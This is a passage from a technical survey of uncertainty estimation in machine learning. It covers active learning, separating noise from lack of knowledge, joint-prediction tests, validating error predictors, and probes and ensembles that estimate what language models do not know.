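The formula for active learning shows why a perfect estimate can fail, because an odd image may have a high excess risk even though labeling it would do little to improve the network's predictions on other images. The batches in this experiment probably made this problem worse, because the learner requested up to 500 labels at a time and the highest-scoring images may resemble one another. With one label per image, the learner also chose many ambiguous images, for which a single label describes the truth poorly. It lagged mainly in the early rounds, and after the last round it was slightly ahead of random selection on five of the seven collections.

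Success in active learning is evidence of a well-chosen training set, but only weak evidence of a good uncertainty estimate. One comparison tested 31 ways of choosing which images to label for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. Under log loss, average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how small the retrained networks' excess risk was, but only 0.17 with how well a dropout-based estimate ordered that excess risk.

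### Whether separate estimates measure separate things

Many methods return one estimate of the noise and another of the epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues checked whether the two estimates differ in practice. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods of this kind, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. The researchers conclude that the methods fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

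They accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images and networks therefore know less about them. But they estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 at most. They also found that a score from an ordinary network's output had a correlation of only 0.15 with a score for how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. However, they had tuned the distance score to detect the same distortions they tested it on, and its advantage disappeared under stronger ones. Given the analysis by Paplhám and colleagues, this pair of scores separates noise from unfamiliarity, which is different from separating noise from excess risk.

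Paplhám and colleagues object that a high correlation between the estimates may be correct. The true noise and the true excess risk on CIFAR-10H have a rank correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates of them would also be highly correlated. This objection greatly weakens the CIFAR-10 result. It weakens the ImageNet result less, because the estimates there correlate much more strongly than the correlation between the true quantities would explain.

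Better evidence comes from data on which the true components differ. Paplhám and colleagues scored methods on how close they come to the best trade-offs between noise and excess risk, where 0 is optimal and 1 is a random order. On two DCIC collections where the true components are nearly unrelated, the typical method scored 0.40 and 0.28 with the best weighted sum of its two estimates, only 4% and 9% better than with the better estimate alone. The original conclusion therefore seems right for these methods, though a high correlation alone doesn't prove it.

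### Predicting several labels at once

Another kind of test grades predictions of several labels together, so it doesn't need a true label distribution. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two coins, which differ in the same way as the ambiguous and the mixed X-rays. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. For two tosses of the second coin, the right prediction is a probability of 0.5 for two heads and 0.5 for two tails. A model that treats the tosses as independent gives the actual result a probability of only 0.25, so its log loss is 1.39 nats instead of 0.69.

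In *From Predictions to Decisions*, Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) prove that good performance in a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. For example, someone who wants as many heads as possible should try the second coin first, because one toss shows whether to keep it.

The Neural Testbed generates classification problems from random neural networks, so the true probabilities are known. The table gives the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions.

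| | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The prior functions are fixed random networks, one added to each member, which keep the members' predictions different where there is little data. The methods score almost the same on single labels, but on ten labels the ordinary ensemble is hardly better than one network, while the prior functions reduce the divergence by a quarter. Performance in a sequential decision task correlated strongly with the ten-label scores but not significantly with the single-label scores.

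With many input features, ten random inputs are usually nearly unrelated, so the joint score adds nothing. If there are a thousand different coins, ten random tosses include a repeated coin only about 4% of the time. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, therefore draw two inputs at random and fill all ten places from these two. Using only one input would be too lenient, because a model that treats all coins as the same coin could get a perfect score. On ten real datasets, the methods again had similar single-label scores and very different joint scores, and their ranking closely matched the one on simulated data.

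However, the real datasets have only one label per input, and the test reuses that label whenever the input is repeated. If an ambiguous image is labelled "cat" and appears five times, a model that correctly treats the five labels as independent 50:50 draws gives five "cat" labels a probability of 0.03, while a model that wrongly treats the image as having one definite but unknown label gives them 0.5. On noisy data, the test therefore favours models that treat noise as lack of knowledge.

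A joint-prediction test can't evaluate an error predictor, because the predictor outputs a single expected loss, not a distribution over labels. If the predictor uses an ensemble's disagreement as one of its stationarizing features, the test can still evaluate that ensemble.

### Validating an error predictor

Most evaluations of error predictors compare their scores with observed losses. Let $s(x)$ be the score and $L$ the loss on a held-out example. At each input, $L$ averages to the noise plus the excess risk, so

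$$\mathrm{Cov}(s,L)=\mathrm{Cov}(s,A)+\mathrm{Cov}(s,ER)$$

A score can be high because of either term. On the three routes above, the noise alone has a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the pointwise risk and −0.78 with the excess risk. An error predictor that had learned only the noise would look successful, even though it would rank the routes in the reverse order of their excess risk.

If the noise is the same everywhere, the first term is zero, and if the noise is very small, the term can't contribute much. In those cases, a correlation with observed loss supports a claim about epistemic uncertainty. DEUP's result on house numbers supports such a claim because the right answer was "no" for all ten object classes, even where the digits were hard to read. Its result on drug combinations is evidence only about total error. Even where the noise varies, the same correlation is the right test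 for a system that has to avoid large losses.

Testing a claim about excess risk on noisy data requires more than one outcome for at least some test inputs, or a simulation with known truth like the one by Jiménez and colleagues. Fifty labels per input are not always necessary. Under squared loss, the expected product of the predictor's errors on two independent outcomes for the same input equals the excess risk, so averaging these products over the accepted inputs gives an unbiased estimate of each point on the regret-coverage curve. The same method works for the Brier loss if the products are summed over the classes. Two outcomes per input are not enough to find the best possible order of the inputs, which the rescaling requires, but two scores for the same main predictor can be compared without that order.

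The number of pairs matters because individual products vary widely. For a route with a noise variance of 4 and an excess risk of 4, the products have a standard deviation of about 6.9 if the two errors are independent. It takes 192 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.5.

The same pairs can also show whether the estimates are the right size. Among inputs with an estimated excess risk near 4, the average product should also be near 4. Ranking measures can't replace this check when the estimate will be used as an amount, for example to decide whether an expert's opinion is worth its cost.

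The comparison should include the noise estimate and the self-entropy estimate as separate scores. If either ranks inputs by excess risk as well as the error predictor does, the test is no evidence that the error predictor has isolated lack of knowledge. This will often happen on data like CIFAR-10H, so the test data should include many noisy inputs that the learner understands well and many clear inputs that it understands poorly. The test data should also come from the hospitals, routes or cameras where the system will be used, because the relation between features and excess risk may differ there.

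Error predictors still largely lack such validation. Mucsányi and colleagues included two in their benchmark, but graded epistemic uncertainty estimates by how well the estimates detected distorted images. Wizgall and colleagues came closer with a simulated benchmark that used a target based on excess risk, but they included only one error predictor.

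## Predicting what a language model does not know

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. As with any classifier, spread-out probabilities can come from noise or from lack of knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both cases with text about a Swedish lake. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", there is essentially one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability over several lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and even the Bayes predictor would spread its probability over them.

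The second model is usually a probe, a small network that takes one of the language model's hidden states as input. A hidden state is the list of numbers that one of the model's layers computes at a given token. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) observes that most uncertainty methods for language models estimate whether an answer is correct, and that few separate noise from lack of knowledge. The meaning of a probe's output therefore depends on how its designers labelled the training examples.

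### Correctness of the model's own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and compared each with the reference answer. If 20 answers were right, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output of the network, read at the last token of the question, then learned the fraction of correct answers, here 0.67.

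This output is an error predictor for a loss that counts wrong answers. The 30 samples vary the model's answer while the reference answer stays fixed, so they are not a snapshot. They average out the model's randomness and contain no information about noise in the outcome. Trivia questions with one right answer have no such noise, so the whole expected loss is excess risk.

For other questions, whether a model answers correctly is a poor guide to what it knows. Varoquaux (2025), in *Uncertainty in the LLM era*, asks what shirt he is wearing today. A language model will usually get this wrong, so its answer is labelled "I don't know", but a better model with the same input would do no better. Kadavath and colleagues mention the opposite problem, where a model is right without knowing the answer, and credit Owain Evans with pointing it out. A model asked to name a composite number between 1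 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

The predictions might also reflect which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different data. Model A's average prediction was 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only model B answered correctly. B's average was 0.48 on the questions only B answered correctly and 0.41 on those only A did. The predictions therefore contain a little information about the particular model. They also depend on the text in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the predicted probability rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question.

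### Differences among sampled answers

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) use semantic entropy as the prediction target, which, unlike correctness labels, doesn't require reference answers. They sample ten answers to a question, and another language model groups the answers that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution of answers across these groups. It is zero if all ten answers mean Paris, and 1.03 nats if five mean Naples, three mean Rome and two mean Berlin.

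Sampling several answers to every new question means the system needs five to ten times as much computation to run. Kossen and colleagues therefore train a linear probe to predict from a single hidden state whether the semantic entropy is high or low. They set the threshold between high and low so that the values in each group are as close as possible to that group's average. The probe can use a hidden state from before the model starts its answer.

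Semantic entropy is roughly an estimate of one model's entropy over meanings. It doesn't measure disagreement between models, because all ten answers come from the same model. It is high for "Name a city in France", where a model may have nothing left to learn. It also can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every answer. Varoquaux shows a machine-written biography that puts Einstein's birth on January 14, 1879, two months too early. If all ten samples contained that date, the semantic entropy would be zero.

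Kossen and colleagues found that their probes transferred to new sets of questions better than probes trained on correctness, but did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from samples. They suggest that entropy is easier to predict from the hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, though a probe, once trained, needs no samples.

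### Confidence of a larger model

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues wanted labels that separate noise from lack of knowledge in ordinary text, where no reference answer exists. They compared a small model with a larger one from the same family:

1. Run both models on the same text and compute the entropy of each prediction of the next token.
2. Keep the tokens where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits. Two bits is the entropy of an even choice among four tokens.
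3. Label a token "lack of knowledge" if the large model's entropy is below 0.2 bits, which roughly means that one token has at least 97% of the probability. Label it "noise" if the two entropies are within 0.1 bits of each other. Discard the rest.
4. Discard further examples until both labels are equally common after each preceding token.

The second step uses a narrow range because the entropies of the two models are strongly correlated, and a probe could otherwise succeed by copying the small model's entropy. Within the range, the best rule based on that entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54. The last step removes other shortcuts, such as learning that almost anything can follow a full stop. The training text came from Wikipedia articles created after the LLaMA models' training data ended, so the large model could not have memorized them.

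The probe reads a hidden state from the middle layers of the small model and predicts the label, so the large model is needed only to train the probe. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained on Wikipedia, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Test text | LLaMA 7, labels from LLaMA 30 | LLaMA 7, labels from LLaMA 65 | Pythia 1.4, labels from Pythia 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
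| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

For the LLaMA models, probes trained on encyclopedia articles score far above chance on code, so they can't rely only on Wikipedia's vocabulary. But the test is easier than real use because it leaves out the tokens between the two classes. With a single boundary at 1 bit and no gap, the 0.93 in the middle column fell to 0.83. In ordinary text, where the classes are unequal in size, the method tends to miss many of the tokens it should flag, but the ones it does flag are usually right.

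The large model is used as a substitute for the Bayes predictor, but it has not learned everything. When neither model has learned a fact, both are uncertain and the token is wrongly labeled "noise". The large model may also have memorized a passage that nobody could predict from its context. Its predictions are then confident, so the small model's justified uncertainty is labeled "lack of knowledge". Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

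Using entropy creates two more problems. Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread, not which tokens it favours. If the small model divides its probability evenly among four wrong words and the large model divides its probability evenly among four right words, both have an entropy of 2 bits, and the example is labelled "noise". If the small model is confidently wrong, its entropy is below 2 bits, so the example never reaches the probe.

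Subtracting the large model's loss from the small model's, as in the reducible holdout loss, would avoid these two problems. On average, though, the difference would equal the small model's excess risk only where the large model has no excess risk.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model. They put a candidate continuation into the prompt, repeated the original text after it, and measured how readily the model copied the candidate. The method resembles pair prediction but doesn't require training on pairs. The AUROC was about 0.7 for the smallest LLaMA model and close to chance for the Pythia models.

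### Questions that no model can answer with certainty

A larger model is unnecessary if real outcomes are available. Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, use them to estimate how much of a model's lack of knowledge remains after calibration. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the model's probability of a yes, $p^*$ the true probability, and $c$ the actual share of yes among all questions that receive the same $p$. Under squared loss, the average excess risk splits into two parts:

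$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-p^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big]$$

The first part is the calibration loss, which recalibration removes. The second is the grouping loss, the variance of the true probability among inputs that get the same prediction. In the earlier example, the model predicts 0.7 for both light parcels, whose true probability is 0.9, and heavy ones, whose true probability is 0.5. The calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.04.

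Varoquaux's talk outlines how to estimate the grouping loss. A decision tree, which divides inputs into groups using a series of simple questions, is trained on part of the data to predict the difference $Y-c$. The method then uses held-out labels to compute the average difference in each group. If the tree separates light from heavy parcels, the averages are 0.2 and −0.2, and their mean square is 0.04. If it doesn't separate them by weight, the result is zero, so any given tree captures only part of the grouping loss. Small groups also need a correction, because chance makes their squared averages too large.

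Melo and colleagues' estimators are consistent, meaning they approach the true value as the data grow. This doesn't conflict with the X-ray example, because consistency requires the groups to eventually become fine enough to capture every relevant difference.

The method suits questions whose answers are noisy. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), for example, has language models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from census characteristics that don't determine income. One version of Mixtral gave Black people scores averaging 0.17 lower than those of Asian people with the same true probability. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) had already found substantial grouping loss in language models' confidence, with clear differences between questions about more and less popular subjects.

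Melo and colleagues found substantial grouping loss on question answering with inherent noise. The loss was smaller in larger models and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. An earlier abstract of the paper reported that instruction tuning increased the loss, so the finding about model size seems more reliable.

They also estimate excess decision risk, the expected loss from acting on the model's probability instead of the true one. Suppose promising punctual delivery earns the parcel company €4 if the parcel is on time and costs it €6 if the parcel is late. The promise makes money on average if the probability of punctuality is above 0.6. The model always predicts 0.7, so the company makes the promise for every parcel. For light parcels this is the right decision, so the excess decision risk is zero. For heavy parcels the promise loses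 €1 on average, so the excess decision risk is €1, although the excess risk under squared loss is 0.04 for both kinds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) had earlier divided the average of this loss into a part that recalibration can remove and a part due to grouping loss.

One use is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and passes some questions to larger, more expensive ones. The small model should pass on the question about Einstein's birth date if it is uncertain of the answer, but passing on the question about the shirt wastes money. Melo and colleagues pass on the predictions with high excess decision risk, and their cascades reached higher accuracy at lower cost than competing methods. Varoquaux shows a cascade of four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tree's averages could also correct the small model directly, since a second model that can detect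 an error can usually correct it. A larger model is then worth paying for only where it is more accurate than the corrected small one.

### What an ensemble of language models can reach

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, ask how much of a language model's excess risk shows up as disagreement. They compared pairs of published models of similar size and also trained their own small models. Let $\bar L$ be the average log loss of the ensemble's members, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the aleatoric uncertainty. Then

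$$\bar L-E=(\bar L-L_{\text{ens}})+(L_{\text{ens}}-E)$$

Combining the members removes the first bracket, the visible part. The second bracket, the invisible part, includes every error the members share. This decomposition is the log-loss version of the earlier identity for squared loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, so the visible part at each token depends only on how the members' predictions differ.

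Both parts shrink as models grow, roughly as powers of the number of parameters $N$. In one family, whose members differ only in their random seed, the visible part falls as $N^{-0.162}$ and the invisible part as $N^{-0.240}$. A tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part by 31% and the invisible part by 42%. If the visible part made up 20% of the excess risk before the increase, it would make up 23% after it.

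This changes the interpretation of a finding in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses as models become more complex. Kirsch suggested that a large network already acts like an ensemble internally. In the 2026 data, disagreement does shrink, but the error it misses shrinks faster. How much faster is uncertain because the missed error, unlike the measured disagreement, is calculated using the aleatoric uncertainty of natural text, which nobody knows. Estimates run from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte, and at some values in that range, the share of the error that disagreement captures hardly grows.

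Recalibrating the team's own models lowered their loss by less than 1% of the estimated excess risk, so nearly all of their excess risk is grouping loss, which a calibration curve can't show.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated the excess risk at each position in a text from the divergence between a smaller model's prediction and a large reference model's. Among the larger public models, disagreement ranked positions by this estimate better than either entropy or a linear probe like that of Ahdritz and colleagues. The reference model has gaps of its own, so the test can't reveal errors that the reference model shares with the smaller models.

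A drawback of using disagreement is that it requires several models with separate training histories. According to the fitted law, sharing the first half of training reduces disagreement between ensemble members by about 63%. A LoRA ensemble, which needs fewer computing resources, adds different small sets of trainable weights to one pretrained network. Its disagreement was a further two to four times smaller than that of fully trained branches from the same point. Such an ensemble can look confident mainly because its members have so much in common.

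### New subjects and new models

A probe is most useful on questions that are unlike its training set and whose answers nobody has checked. Kadavath and colleagues tested how well probes do on such questions, using their largest model (52 billion parameters). The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually answers correctly from the others. The last column is for a probe trained on the tasks in the first four rows.

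| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

More varied training helped even on school mathematics, which neither training set included. The values of the estimates transferred less well than their ranking. On the story task, the output trained on trivia gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its squared error was 0.43, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

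More recent tests on smaller models also found weak transfer. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of probe on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, the latter about obscure people and things. The ordinary probe predicts whether an answer is correct. For the other kind, the researchers add "True" or "False" after the answer, and the probe predicts whether that word is the right verdict.

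| AUROC | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ordinary probe | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2, added verdict | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2, ordinary probe | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2, added verdict | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary probe | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5, added verdict | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Adding the verdict improved transfer in five of six cases. Part of the weakness on PopQA may come from the labels, because the models often replied with a question about which person or thing was meant, and these replies were labeled wrong.

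Bhandari and colleagues attribute the improvement to balanced labels. A verdict is right half the time, whether the answer is correct or incorrect, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone predicts whether the verdict is right. The combination still can. If short answers are usually correct, a probe can do well by accepting "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. The two kinds of probe also read hidden states at different tokens, so the cause of the improvement remains unclear.

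Training on more than one dataset doesn't always help. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained two kinds of probe on two question sets and tested them on a third, and neither transferred robustly. The paper suggests that the sets differ too much in answer format and type of error. These 2026 tests are weak evidence about the largest current models. Bhandari and colleagues' models have only two to three billion parameters, and Kadavath and colleagues found that transfer from trivia generally improved with model size.

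Another difficulty is that capable models make few mistakes on easy questions, which leaves a probe few errors to learn from. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) alters a language model to make it less certain, trains a probe on the altered model's answers to easy questions, and then applies the probe to the original model on hard ones. The probe therefore has to work on both a different model and harder questions than it was trained on.

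Hidden states have no common format across models, so a new language model normally needs a new probe. *Grounding Probes* (2026) avoids this by having a separate observer model read the text and training the probe on the observer's hidden states. The same probe can then check text from many language models, including those whose hidden states are secret. On HaluEval, which was not in the training data, the detection scores were between 0.84 and 0.94. These scores aren't comparable with those of Bhandari and colleagues, who withheld the source passages that these probes need to judge whether an answer is grounded. Such a probe estimates whether a text contains an error, but has no direct information about what the writing model knew. Replacing the observer means training the probe again. The default threshold for flagging a text was further off on new data than on familiar data, so a user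 would have to set it again with newly labelled examples.
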